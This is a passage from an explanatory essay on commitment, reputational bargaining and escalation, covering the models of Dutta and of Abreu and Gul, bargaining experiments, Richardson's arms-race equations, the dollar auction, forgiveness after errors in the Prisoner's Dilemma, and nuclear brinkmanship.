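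Dutta shows that for any q there is an equilibrium in which both sides make incompatible demands and the deal collapses with probability q². When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of collapse. To see why, suppose that A and B are splitting $100, that each has a 30% chance (q) of being stuck with his demand, and that both plan to ask for $50. If A asks for $70 instead, a free B does better to accept, which gets him $37 on average, than to hold out, which gets him $35. A then averages $49 if he is stuck, because B gives way 70% of the time. If A is free, he gives way too. He gets $50 if B is stuck and $60 if B is free, because they split the difference when both give way. Overall A averages about $55, which is more than the $50 he would get under the plan, so asking for $50 each is not an equilibrium.

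Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, as Dutta describes it, a commitment holds with a fixed probability, however much the bargainer demands, and in equilibrium both sides demand everything. Suppose two people each try to commit to taking all of $100. They split it evenly if both attempts fail and get nothing if both succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, each person averages $50 × (1 − q²), which is $37.50 when q is 50% and $9.50 when q is 90%. Someone who didn't try would get $50 if the other's attempt failed and nothing if it succeeded, for averages of $25 and $5. Trying gives a higher average at any q between 0 and 100%.

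This is harsher than the driving game, where trying to commit against a determined opponent stopped being worthwhile once s passed 10%. A driver facing someone bound to go straight can still avoid a crash by swerving, but a bargainer facing a demand for the entire $100 gets nothing whether he concedes or not, so he may as well commit too. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the result also depends on negotiators being able to attempt commitments only before the talks begin, and on the possibility that those attempts may fail.

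Dutta objects to treating the chance of success as fixed. If I demand $90 of $100, you gain only $10 by giving way, so even a modest cost of backing down will stop you. A greedier demand therefore makes the opponent's commitment more likely to hold. In Dutta's main model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before they decide whether to back down. Disagreement then disappears if both face the same cost. If their costs are independent, it can occur only when low costs are more common than they would be if every value were equally likely. Dutta is thinking of politicians, who often learn how much the public will mind a retreat only after making their demands. In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers who know each other well agree at once.

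Very unreliable commitments do little harm in any of these models. At q = 10%, Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers lose only 50 cents each. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* proves more generally that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to nothing, every equilibrium approaches the generalised Nash solution, a standard formula for dividing gains that gives two identical bargainers half each.

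Larger groups can do worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020) studies groups that need unanimous agreement and finds that there may be many equilibria, differing in how many members' commitments have to fail before the group can settle. If five commitments all had to fail in the same round, and each independently failed half the time, the group would reach a deal in one round out of 32 on average.

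### How long does a standoff last?

If commitments can wear off, each bargainer has a reason to wait for the other's to wear off first. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments decay at random, and negotiators whose commitments have decayed can make new ones. This leads to a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give up loses the prize. In the standard model of such a contest in bargaining, Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), a bargainer only has to suspect that the other side will never give in, as in the chain-store game, and no commitment devices are needed.

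Two players divide a dollar. Player 1 demands a share a1 and player 2 demands a share a2, and the demands add up to more than 1. Either can end the standoff at any time by accepting what the other has left, so player 1 gets 1 − a2 by conceding and player 2 gets 1 − a1. They lose by waiting because they discount later money at rates r1 and r2. At a rate of 0.1, a dollar that arrives after seven periods is worth about 50 cents now. Neither player can hurt the other except by delaying, so the model does not cover growing retaliation.

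Each player may be an obstinate type, who always makes the same demand and never accepts less. Player 1 is obstinate with probability z1, and player 2 with probability z2. A player who is not obstinate, whom Abreu and Gul call rational, can concede at any time or pretend to be obstinate.

Nobody offers a compromise because a player who lowers his demand reveals that he isn't obstinate, while his opponent still might be. Roger Myerson had shown in 1991 that a bargainer in that position soon gives in completely if the two can exchange offers quickly. Abreu and Gul use this to prove that when both sides can make frequent offers, the exact procedure doesn't matter, and each player effectively has only two options, to keep pretending to be obstinate or to concede.

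Suppose player 2 puts off conceding for a short while. This costs him interest on the 1 − a1 he could have had already, or r2(1 − a1) per period. In return, player 1 may concede first, which would give player 2 his full demand a2 instead of 1 − a1, a gain of a1 + a2 − 1. If player 1 concedes at a rate of λ1 per period, waiting is worth λ1(a1 + a2 − 1) to player 2. If that were more than the interest, player 2 would keep waiting, and if it were less, he would concede immediately. The standoff can continue with both sides gradually dropping out only if the two are equal, which gives

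λ1 = r2(1 − a1)/(a1 + a2 − 1).

Player 1 concedes at the rate that keeps player 2 undecided about whether to concede, so that rate depends on player 2's impatience. Player 2's rate comes from the same formula with the two players' numbers swapped.

As rational players concede, those who remain are increasingly likely to be obstinate. If player 1 is still holding out at time t, the chance that he is obstinate has grown from z1 to z1e^(λ1t). It reaches 100% at T1 = −ln(z1)/λ1, when every rational player 1 has conceded. For player 2, the chance reaches 100% at T2 = −ln(z2)/λ2.

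Both players' probabilities of being obstinate must reach 100% at the same time. If player 1 were certain to be obstinate while player 2 might still be rational, a rational player 2 would concede immediately. A rational player 1 would expect this and wait instead of conceding just beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate. So if T1 and T2 differ, the player with the later time must concede at the start with some probability. If he doesn't concede then, his opponent thinks him more likely to be obstinate, and this higher starting probability lets him reach 100% at the same time as his opponent.

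The table works this out for four cases, with both discount rates at 0.1.

| Demands | Chance of being obstinate | Rational player 1's average | Rational player 2's average | Longest a rational player holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 5% and 5% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15 periods |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 5% and 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 240 periods |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 5% and 1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 15 periods |
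| 0.5 and 0.6 | 5% and 5% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 6 periods |

When both players demand 0.6 of the dollar, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 per period. Half of these standoffs end within two periods, but some last 15, and one in 400 never ends because both players are obstinate. A rational player averages 40 cents, the same as he would get by conceding at the start. Two rational players therefore average 80 cents between them, and the other 20 cents are lost to delay.

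When both players demand 90 cents of the dollar, conceding gets a player only 10 cents, so he loses little by waiting and stands to gain 80 cents more if the other concedes first. Each player's rate of conceding drops to 0.0125 per period, half of the standoffs last more than 27 periods, and delay uses up 80 cents of the dollar.

Making obstinate players rarer doesn't help two players who are otherwise identical. If both demand 60 cents of a dollar and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, rational players still average 40 cents, and the longest standoff grows to 69 periods. Nearly all of the waste comes from rational players pretending to be obstinate.

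An obstinate player also does almost as well as a rational one. With demands of 0.6, he averages 39.6 cents, less than half a cent below what a rational player gets, because nearly all his opponents are bluffing and will give in before long. But if everyone knew that nobody was obstinate, two equally patient players could take 50 cents each. Obstinate players' reputation causes this loss, but most of it falls on others, who have to treat bluffers as possibly obstinate because they can't tell the difference.

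### Why unequal bargainers waste less

In the third case, both still demand 0.6, but the chance of obstinacy is 5% for player 1 and only 1% for player 2. That chance would reach 100% after 15 periods for player 1 and after 23 for player 2. Player 2 therefore concedes at the start with probability 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80%. If he doesn't, the chance that he is obstinate jumps from 1% to 5%, the same as player 1's, and the two continue from equal positions.

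A rational player 1 now averages 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 cents, while player 2 still averages 40. Delay costs them only 4 cents together, down from 20. Equal players waste money because neither has more reason to give in first, so each waits until waiting has used up everything he might have gained. Once both know who would lose a long standoff, that player usually gives in immediately. He is no worse off, since he was never going to average more than 40 cents.

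A player can also create this asymmetry by asking for less. In the last row of the table, player 1 demands 0.5 and player 2 still demands 0.6. Player 2 gains more by conceding, so player 1 has to concede faster to keep player 2 undecided between conceding and waiting. If player 1 holds out anyway, he looks obstinate sooner. Player 2 gives in at the start 45% of the time, and player 1 averages about 4.5 cents more despite asking for 10 cents less.

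The advantage grows as obstinacy gets rarer. When each side has a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, player 2 gives in at once 94% of the time, and player 1 averages 49 cents. Abreu and Gul prove that if there are obstinate types for a wide enough range of demands, the waste disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero on both sides, and the split depends only on the players' patience. A player whose opponent is twice as impatient gets two thirds. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the best-known bargaining model without obstinate players, gives the same split.

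All of this assumes that each side correctly predicts the other's strategy. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey, describes what happens without that assumption. If your opponent is rational and thinks there is a chance z that you are committed to whatever you announce, you can guarantee yourself 1/(1 − ln z) of the dollar by demanding that much at first and then raising your demand to make up for any delay. This is 25 cents if z is 5%, and 13 cents if z is one in a thousand. A small reputation for firmness is therefore worth having even against a rational opponent whose strategy you can't predict, though it guarantees you much less than half the dollar.

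### When the other side can walk away

In Abreu and Gul's model, a player who becomes convinced that his opponent is obstinate can do no better than concede. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel asked in 2002 what would change if he could leave instead. Suppose that both players demand 60 cents of a dollar, that each would get 45 by leaving, and that they would split the dollar evenly if neither could be obstinate. A player who convinces his opponent that he will never yield now drives her away, because 45 cents is better than the 40 he is offering. Pretending to be obstinate gains him nothing, so rational players agree at once on 50 cents each.

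The result depends on where the 45 cents come from. Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a model by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci in which leaving means going back to a market to look for another partner. If finding one takes almost no time and both sides demand 60 cents, the two together get only 80 cents on average, the same as two equal players who can't leave. There are no early concessions, because they would make the market so attractive that people would return to it instead of conceding to their current partner.

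A court, an arbitrator or a war can also end a standoff. In the model in Ekmekci and Zhang's *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (2024), only a player with a justified claim wants an outside ruling, though a player with a weak claim can bluff by issuing an ultimatum. Being able to issue ultimatums isn't always an advantage, because a player who could issue one and doesn't gives his opponent some evidence that his claim is weak. A bluffer benefits only if his reputation starts out neither very good nor very bad, and even then he may not benefit if going to court is expensive for him or cheap for the other side.

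Mediators sometimes ask each side in private whether it would accept a certain deal, and announce it only if both say yes. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, this can shorten an Abreu–Gul standoff, but only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have said yes. If the mediator always announced a deal that both had accepted, a side that said yes and heard nothing would know that the other had refused. A flexible bargainer could then say no to pass for an obstinate one.

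### What people do in experiments

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. The two sides made simultaneous demands. If the demands clashed, either side could give in at any time, but neither could change its demand. Some subjects faced a computer that always made the same demand and never conceded, and subjects couldn't tell whether their opponent was a person or a computer. In a control version, all the opponents were people.

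Subjects made the computer's demand more often when computers were present, as the theory predicts for people who want to seem obstinate. Some asked for only what that demand would leave them, which avoids a standoff with anyone who makes it, but many others asked for an even split. Subjects made aggressive demands too often, and their conflicts lasted longer than the model predicts, so real people may waste more than the table above shows, even when the model describes their reasoning fairly well.

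A later experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, which Fanning and Wolitzky summarise, added the option of walking away. Fewer subjects copied the computers' aggressive demands, as Compte and Jehiel would expect. But subjects walked away so readily that they wasted about as much as before.

The commitments people choose for themselves can be surprisingly modest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena divided €12 in pairs, over 16 rounds with a different partner each time. The proposer made a single offer, and if it failed, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should commit to €10, because the proposer would still get €2 and could do no better, but nobody did. In another version, both players could commit at the same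 time, and each side mostly committed to €6.

Across the two versions, responders' commitments averaged about €6.45. By the late rounds, pairs with commitments reached agreement almost every time, while pairs without them still had a significant number of failures. Two never-yield policies do no harm if both sides insist on half. Chlaß and Miettinen think subjects were returning kindness for kindness and wanted both sides to have a fair choice of options.

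People find it much harder to agree on what is fair when there are two plausible answers. Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran a series of experiments around 1980, described in Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013). Pairs of subjects, who could send each other almost any message, had a fixed time to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, and got nothing if they failed. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other.

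One obvious division is an equal split of the tickets. Another gives 80 tickets to the subject with the $5 prize, so that both subjects can expect to win $4. If that subject holds out for 80 tickets and the other holds out for 50, their demands exceed the total by 30, and each can sincerely believe that the other is being greedy. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the version of the experiment. Failures were most common when both subjects knew enough to argue for more than one fair division, or when it wasn't public who knew what.

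People also don't seem to become more careful when they learn that the other side has committed. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Responders behaved the same either way. In the driving game, this would mean tearing out your wheel even after seeing the other driver tear out his. A population that behaves this way won't settle at 10% of drivers being bound, because nobody is reacting to the crashes.

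### When stubborn people are common

In Abreu and Gul's model, talks never reach a deal only if both sides are obstinate, so this should be very rare when few people are obstinate. Evidence from actual haggling doesn't fit this well. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) cites a study by Backus and colleagues (2020) of eBay's Best Offer system, where buyers and sellers can exchange offers on an item, which found that a significant portion of negotiations ended without a deal after a delay. For a tenth of all negotiations to fail because both sides were obstinate, about 32% of bargainers on each side would have to be obstinate, and for a quarter to fail for this reason, half would.

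That is probably too high for eBay, because some of these buyers and sellers may have had no price that suited both, and others could have found a better deal elsewhere. But it is a reason to doubt results that hold only when obstinacy is extremely rare. Sanktjohanser also mentions David Card's 1990 finding that longer strikes tended to end in lower wage settlements. That would make sense if long strikes usually happen when the employer really won't yield.

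Obstinate people may also persist in a population because flexibility has a disadvantage. In a 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, rational players' extra sophistication slightly reduces their payoffs, so obstinate types never die out. If some of these types always demand, say, 70% of the gains, there must be others who always demand 30%. The modest types survive by making deals with the greedy ones. They also keep out anyone greedier, since a newcomer who demands 80% can't reach a deal with someone who insists on 30%.

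Abreu and Gul's obstinate types have no say in what they demand, but in Sanktjohanser's own model, stubborn players choose their opening demand and can never concede afterwards. Rational players can concede at any time. A politician who knows that she can't back down later, for example, will think carefully about what to ask for. Sanktjohanser cites Theresa May, who announced "red lines" for Brexit in 2017 and risked severe penalties in Parliament and her own party if she crossed them. She knew more about those penalties than her European counterparts did.

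Because of this, Abreu and Gul's clear prediction no longer holds. When stubborn players are rare, there are symmetric equilibria in which players average anything between 0 and 50 cents of the dollar. For example, if everyone asks for either 10 cents or 95 cents, in the right proportions, each averages about 14 cents. A player who made a more sensible demand would gain nothing if her opponent took the unexpected demand as proof that she was bluffing and refused to concede. In Abreu and Gul's model, someone who asks for half may always be one of the types who insist on half, so an opponent can't be sure that she is bluffing. Sanktjohanser finds that adding a few of these simple types brings back an even split in equilibria where rational and stubborn players make the same demands, though only as stubborn players of every kind become vanishingly rare.

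When nearly everyone is stubborn, players in any symmetric equilibrium either agree on half each almost at once or insist on everything and end up with almost nothing. Demands in between are unstable. For example, if 90% of people were stubborn and the usual demands were a third and four fifths of the dollar they were dividing, a stubborn player would do better to ask for a fifth, which she could get from anyone, than to risk deadlock with another stubborn player.

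The same fear can make stubborn people demand less than rational ones. In one of Sanktjohanser's equilibria, half the population is stubborn and asks for a third of the dollar, while the rational half asks for four fifths. Two stubborn players agree immediately and split the dollar evenly. A rational player who meets a stubborn one gives in at once and gets two thirds. A standoff happens only when two rational players meet, and it leaves them with 20 cents each. Stubborn players ask for less because, unlike rational players, they can't back down later if they ask for too much.

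## What turns a standoff into runaway escalation?

The bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model can hurt each other only by waiting, so they can destroy at most the dollar they are dividing. Neighbours, firms and governments can also retaliate, and how severely they do so usually depends on what the other side has just done. Some of these exchanges fade out or settle into a stalemate, while others keep growing. The simplest mathematical explanation for the difference comes from the study of arms races.

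### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, studied the causes of the two world wars and described an arms race with a pair of equations. Let x be one country's level of arms and y its rival's. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write the equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

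dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. The first country adds arms in proportion to its rival's (ky) and cuts them in proportion to its own (ax), because arms are expensive to keep. It also adds a fixed amount g out of hostility unrelated to current arms. The second country's equation uses l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

Faria and Martynyuk describe a and b as the two countries' self-restraint, and k and l as their mutual fear. If ab is greater than kl, so that restraint outweighs fear, both countries' arms settle at a steady level. If kl is greater, their arms grow without limit.

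Suppose two identical countries each cut their arms at a rate of half their value a year (a = 0.5) and add $10 billion a year out of hostility. If each also adds 40 cents a year out of fear for every dollar of its rival's arms (k = 0.4), both settle at $100 billion, where the $40 billion added out of fear and the $10 billion added out of hostility match the $50 billion cut. If each adds 60 cents instead (k = 0.6), additions exceed cuts at every level. Starting from $100 billion, each country then has about $444 billion of arms after ten years and nearly $1.4 trillion after twenty.

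More hostility raises the level at which an arms race settles, but doesn't make it run away. With k at 0.4, doubling the hostility term g to $20 billion a year doubles the steady level to $200 billion. Faria and Martynyuk warn that this holds only while hostility has a ceiling, and that unlimited propaganda could drive arms up without end.

Suppose a country's rule is to always arm more heavily than its rival. Leaving hostility aside, the country would stop arming at (k/a)y if its rival's arms stayed at y, so the rule means that k is greater than a. If the rival has the same rule, l is greater than b, so kl is greater than ab and the race can't settle. It can still settle if only one of them has the rule. A country that aims for 120% of its rival's level can reach a stable balance only if the rival aims for less than 83% of the country's level.

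A never-yield policy can settle the race or make it run away, depending on which of these numbers it sets to zero. An agent that refuses demands but never retaliates has k = 0, which makes kl zero, so the race settles as long as both sides show any restraint. If the agent instead refuses to cut back because it regards every cutback as a concession, then a = 0 and ab is zero, and the race runs away if both sides react to each other at all.

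Even restrained countries can escalate if they react slowly. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay for gathering intelligence, debating in parliament and building factories. For the two countries with a = 0.5 and k = 0.4, their formula limits the delay to about 1.7 years. With a longer delay, both countries respond to outdated levels and take turns overtaking each other by growing margins. Faria and Martynyuk show that an earlier analysis by Hill mistakenly put the limit three times as high.

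Richardson assumed in his equations that people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", so nobody looks ahead and decides to stop. The equations show where a fixed rule of reaction leads. They are therefore a better guide to agents that have bound themselves to such a rule than to agents that can reconsider.

### Replying slightly too hard

The same arithmetic applies when two sides take turns. Suppose one side does $100 of damage and both mean to reply with equal damage, but their replies are consistently a little too weak or too strong.

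| Each reply, as a share of the last blow | Damage done by the tenth reply | Total damage, including the first blow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $11 | $457 |
| 100% | $100 | $1,100 |
| 120% | $619 | $3,215 |
| 138% | $2,505 | $8,834 |

If each reply does 20% more damage than the blow it answers, the tenth reply does about six times as much damage as the original blow, even though both sides only meant to get even. One side can prevent this by holding back. If it replies at 80% while the other replies at 120%, the damage per blow falls by 4% with each pair of replies, and the quarrel slowly dies away.

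The 38% overshoot in the last row comes from an experiment in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003). Six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's left index finger for three seconds at a time. A motor started each exchange by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. The experimenters told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force increased in every pair, by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, or 38% a turn.

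To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on each person's finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pressed too hard when they pressed directly on their own finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. This is probably because the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and partly cancels the sensation, so a force you produce yourself feels only about half as strong.

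Later studies confirmed this part of the work. In *Functional Connectivity between the Cerebellum and Somatosensory Areas Implements the Attenuation* (2020), 28 people matched six levels of force, and their accuracy again depended on whether they pressed directly or moved a slider. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) reports the same contrast. Both studies tested people individually, so they support the explanation but don't repeat the exchange between pairs.

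The joystick result also limits how far the experiment applies to larger conflicts. A minister who orders an air strike or a tariff doesn't physically feel it, so sensory cancelling can't make her overshoot. Governments may overshoot for other reasons. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, they tend to underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. They also believe circumstances forced them into it and assume the other side knows this, so the other side's reply looks like unprovoked malice. Schoolbooks that leave out a country's past wrongs have a similar effect, because its citizens don't know that others have reason to resent or fear them.

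### Money and effort already spent

A game that the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971 helps explain why neither side may stop even when both can see the harm growing. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay his bid and gets nothing for it.

Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. If A stops, he loses 95 cents. If he bids $1.05 and B stops, he loses only 5 cents. B can then reason the same way, and the bidding goes past the value of the prize. Shubik liked to run the auction at parties, and according to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), the two bidders often paid three to five dollars between them.

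A can have a good reason to keep bidding without making the mistake people often blame, which is being unwilling to write off what he has already spent. By raising his bid 10 cents, he risks losing another 10 cents for a chance to end up 90 cents better off, which is worthwhile if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that B will stop. The calculation is the same whether he has already bid 95 cents or $20. The auction is a kind of war of attrition, in which each bidder can have a good reason for every raise even though the result is terrible.

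Theorists disagree about how far rational bidders would escalate. Many argue that they wouldn't escalate at all. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) argues that this conclusion comes from studying auctions that have to end at some point, and that it doesn't apply to auctions that can go on forever. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017) finds equilibria in which two bidders compete away everything they could have gained, but none in which the auctioneer expects to collect more than a dollar. A single auction can still reach five dollars through bad luck, but if auctions regularly bring in three dollars, the bidders must be misjudging how soon their opponents will stop.

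Laboratory evidence suggests that they do misjudge this, but that they also learn. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2019) compared individuals with groups who decided on their bids together. Few auctions reached the equilibrium outcome. Groups did better on average, but individuals did nearly as well by the final rounds, after more practice than governments in a crisis usually get.

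The best-known evidence that past spending itself makes people continue is a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. He had 240 students make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of its two divisions would receive $10 million, and others read that another manager had made the choice. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the most to the originally chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and Staw attributed it to a need to justify the earlier decision.

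Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave a Polish translation of the task to 365 people. Participants invested more in whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The paper also lists earlier studies with mixed results, including one that found the effect among German participants but not Chinese ones.

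*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), a larger replication with 400 people, did find that responsibility mattered. The table shows the average amount, out of the $20 million, that people gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| | The division did well | The division did badly |
|---|---|---|
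| Participant had chosen it | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

People favoured their own choices whether or not they had succeeded. But they gave a failed choice less money than a successful one, the reverse of Staw's finding. When their choice had failed, they put most of the new money into the other division. So a negotiator who started a dispute may be somewhat slower to drop it than a successor, but this effect looks too weak to explain much runaway escalation. The failing division also couldn't retaliate, and people may behave differently when stopping means losing to someone.

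### Accidents read as intent

The first attack in a standoff may be a mistake. Game theorists study such mistakes with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player using the grim trigger rule cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. Two such players always cooperate if neither makes a mistake.

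Suppose each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, and the other can't tell it was an accident. The probability that both get through a round without a mistake is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. Permanent conflict therefore has a 1.99% chance of starting in each round, and peace lasts about 50 rounds on average. About half of pairs are in permanent conflict after 35 rounds, and only 13% are still cooperating after 100. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% extends the average to about 500 rounds, but the conflict that follows is still permanent.

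A slightly milder rule does hardly any better. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) considers players who cooperate only if both cooperated in the previous round. Two such players can make peace again only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round. With a 1% error rate, this happens on average once in 10,000 rounds of conflict. The peace then lasts about 50 rounds, so they are at peace only about 0.5% of the time.

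Greater care makes this worse. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% makes peace last ten times as long but conflict last a hundred times as long, because ending a conflict takes two mistakes at once. The players may also be stuck with the rule. If cooperating means giving up more than a third of what the other player gains from it, neither can do better by being the only one to switch rules.

Rules that allow forgiveness do much better when players make mistakes. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) compares grim trigger with a rule called Forgiver, which also reacts to a defection but quickly returns to cooperation. Under grim trigger, an opponent's mistake sooner or later turns the player into one who always defects. Forgiving too easily is also risky, because some opponents defect on purpose and will keep doing so if they go unpunished.

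*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) varies the strength of retaliation instead. In a revision game, players prepare their moves and get chances to change them before a deadline. The paper's simulations compared three strengths of retaliation, and the mildest, about a third of full retaliation, did best at every error rate. The stronger the retaliation, the closer the results came to those of grim trigger.

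A permanent conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma does the same harm in every round, but in real disputes the injured side may retaliate too harshly. A small accident can then set off growing retaliation like that shown in the table of replies. A never-yield policy adds to the danger if it treats accepting an apology as a concession, because an apology is one of the few ways to tell an accident from an attack.

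### Does firmness deter or provoke?

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts get worse. In one, the deterrence model, weakness invites attack. A government makes a concession to calm an opponent, but the opponent concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the opponent doesn't believe it and goes too far, which can start a war.

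In the spiral model, firmness provokes the opponent. One government punishes another in the hope of better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first then decides that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral more broadly as any conflict that feeds on itself, and complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of.

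The two models differ on the sign of l in Richardson's equations, the number that measures how the second country reacts to the first one's arms. If firmness provokes the second country, l is positive, and a large enough l makes the arms race escalate without limit. If firmness deters it, the second country cuts back when the first one arms, so l is negative. As long as the first country still arms in response to the second, k is positive, so the product kl is negative and the race always settles.

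Timing and the results of earlier concessions can help show which model applies. If a country was already building warships before anybody threatened it, the threats can't have started the build-up. If a country responds to a concession by soon making larger demands, that supports the deterrence model, while a concession in return supports the spiral model. Neither response is conclusive, since a country may demand more for reasons of its own, and an aggressor can make a small concession to buy time.

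According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the risk of standing firm depends on the opponent's aims and how it sees them. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such an opponent will take any concession as weakness. Standing firm is more dangerous against an aggressor that sincerely believes it is the victim, or a country that wrongly believes its demands are fair. If the demands really are fair, meeting them sets a narrower precedent, and the opponent is less likely to expect further concessions.

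The risk of conceding also depends on how strong the opponent is and what it wants. A strong country is more likely to think its threats produced the concession, so appeasing it is riskier. Some concessions also make the next demand easier to enforce. Giving up a mountain pass that protects the rest of your territory is riskier than giving up an equally valuable island with no military use, even if the opponent isn't yet planning another demand.

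Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, gives the example of Germany's naval build-up before the First World War. Britain was content with the existing order and would have seen little need for an arms race if Germany hadn't threatened it. But leaders often can't tell whether an opponent is content or wants to overturn that order, so they may try to deter a frightened country or reassure an aggressive one. A government that has bound itself never to yield has in effect chosen to deter every opponent, whether aggressive or frightened.

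Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) found support for neither model in its classic form when they analysed 475 international crises from roughly the past century. In *What Is Escalation?*, they used the sequence of moves in each crisis to estimate whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen a crisis. They point out that the same move, such as massing troops on a border, can lead to calm in one crisis and further trouble in the next. Their measure has a weakness, though, because a crisis can also end quickly when one side overruns the other.

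## When do promises of certain retaliation keep the peace between states?

A government that has promised to retaliate may no longer want to when the time comes. Suppose that losing an ally to a rival would do a country 10 units of harm, and a nuclear war with the rival would do it 100. Once the rival has seized the ally, retaliating would raise the harm from 10 to 100. The rival can work this out in advance, so the promise may not deter it.

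In 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would answer even minor attacks on its allies with general nuclear war. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) explains in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on such commitments, that Thomas Schelling also worried that this policy left America a choice between suicide and surrender. If its enemies expected it to choose surrender, the threat would not deter them.

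One solution is to take the choice away from people. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, on which Schelling advised, a computer sets off a doomsday machine as soon as it detects an attack, and nobody can stop it. An enemy that knows about such a machine has every reason to believe it will go off, but in the film the Soviets haven't announced theirs yet. Such a machine would also respond to a false alarm exactly as it would to a real attack. The Soviet Union came closest to building one, with a system called Dead Hand.

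### Raising the risk in steps

Schelling's other solution was brinkmanship, the threat that leaves something to chance. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still make one more likely, for example by putting its forces on alert or ordering pilots to fly close to enemy aircraft. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), retell his analogy of two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel until the other gives in.

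How much risk is worth taking depends on the stakes. In the driving game, going straight was the better choice only while the chance that the other driver was bound to go straight was below 10%. This limit is the driver's critical risk. In general, it equals G/(G + L), where G is the gain from standing firm against someone who yields (1 in the driving game) and L is the loss from standing firm against someone who doesn't (9 in the driving game).

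The country with the threatened ally also has a critical risk of 10%. By standing firm, it avoids a loss of 10 if the rival backs down but loses an extra 90 if there is a war. It would never choose war outright, but it would accept up to a 10% chance of one to keep its ally. Suppose the rival would lose 4 by backing down and 100 in a war, so its critical risk is 4%.

If both sides knew these limits, the rival would back down at once. When they don't know them, they find out by taking risks. Suppose the first step in the crisis carries a 1% risk of war, the second 3% and the third 6%. If the rival holds out through the first two steps and gives in before the third, the two sides will have run a total risk of war of about 4%.

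Evenly matched opponents escalate further. If both will accept up to a 10% risk of war at each step and the fourth step carries a 9% risk, neither gives in during the four steps, and the total chance of war is about 18%. As in the dollar auction, each side weighs only the risk of the next step against what it would lose by stopping, so the risks can add up to more than either would have accepted at the start.

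A government with a never-yield policy will outlast any opponent that would eventually back down, unless war breaks out first. If two governments with this policy face each other and each step of escalation carries a 10% risk of war, they have about a 35% chance of getting through ten steps without one.

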